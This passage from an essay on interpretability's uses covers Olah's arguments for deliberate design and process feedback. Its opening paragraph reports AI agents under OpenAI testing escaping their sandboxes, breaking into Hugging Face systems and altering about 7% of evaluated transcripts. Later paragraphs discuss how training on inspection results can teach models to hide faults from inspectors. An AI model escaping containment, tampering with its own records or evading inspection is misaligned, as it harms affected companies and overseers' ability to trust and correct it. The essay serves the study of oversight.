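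Investigators have sometimes studied an AI system's failures without using interpretability methods. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "interpretability", "mechanistic" and "activation" appear in neither METR's 91-page report on the breach nor OpenAI's 51-page report. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. They also found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, which is a good reason to want evidence from sources other than the agents' own writing.

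### Design and feedback

Olah's second use for interpretability was deliberate design, in which researchers would improve models by understanding why they work instead of trying many changes and keeping whatever scores best. He compared the usual practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have seen only such bridges may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, he argued, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when it is missing.

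Olah argued that researchers learn little more from most experiments than whether the error went up or down, and that they could learn far more by understanding the resulting model. For example, InceptionV1's detectors of three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so adding neurons there might help the network recognize shape. But while his team was working this out, someone else simply added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

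In 2019, his best example of a success was the work on checkerboard artifacts, the grid-like patterns that some networks leave in the images they generate. It had helped get models to do what people intended more than it had raised benchmark scores. The work concerned how such networks enlarge an image, and did not depend on tracing circuits in a trained network.

In most later examples, researchers instead redesigned models to make them readable. SoLU models and weight-sparse transformers are two examples, and Cammarata's readable version of InceptionV1 relied on ordinary improvements to the architecture. Olah had accepted that deliberate design might speed up AI progress, and bet that the gain in safety would be worth it. As far as the public record shows, neither effect has been large.

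The third use, feedback on process, would make interpretability part of training. Developers might correct a model that reaches the right answer by a bad method, as a teacher can when students show their work. Olah and his co-authors had proposed this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, but warned that training would then be optimizing the model to look right in the inspectors' interface, and that if they were not careful, "this may lead to the model fooling us!"

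In an invented example of how this could backfire, 20 of every 100 models have a hidden fault, and an inspection catches 18 of them. If developers discard those 18, 82 models pass, and two of them (2.4%) are faulty. Now suppose developers also train on the inspection's results. Only ten models in 100 are faulty, but training has made their faults harder to detect, and the inspection catches just one. Then 99 models pass, and nine of them (9.1%) are faulty. Training has halved the number of faulty models, but a model that passes is almost four times as likely to be faulty.

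Nobody knows the real numbers, and they could easily favor training on the results. But the uses Anthropic has described are closer to monitoring training than to steering it. One example is tracking test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Lindsey's team also hopes to catch misbehavior as it arises in training. After reviewing Opus 4.6, METR recommended, in line with the 2018 warning, that Anthropic set aside some of its assessment techniques and never use them to adjust a model, so that at least those results would reflect how the model behaves in general.
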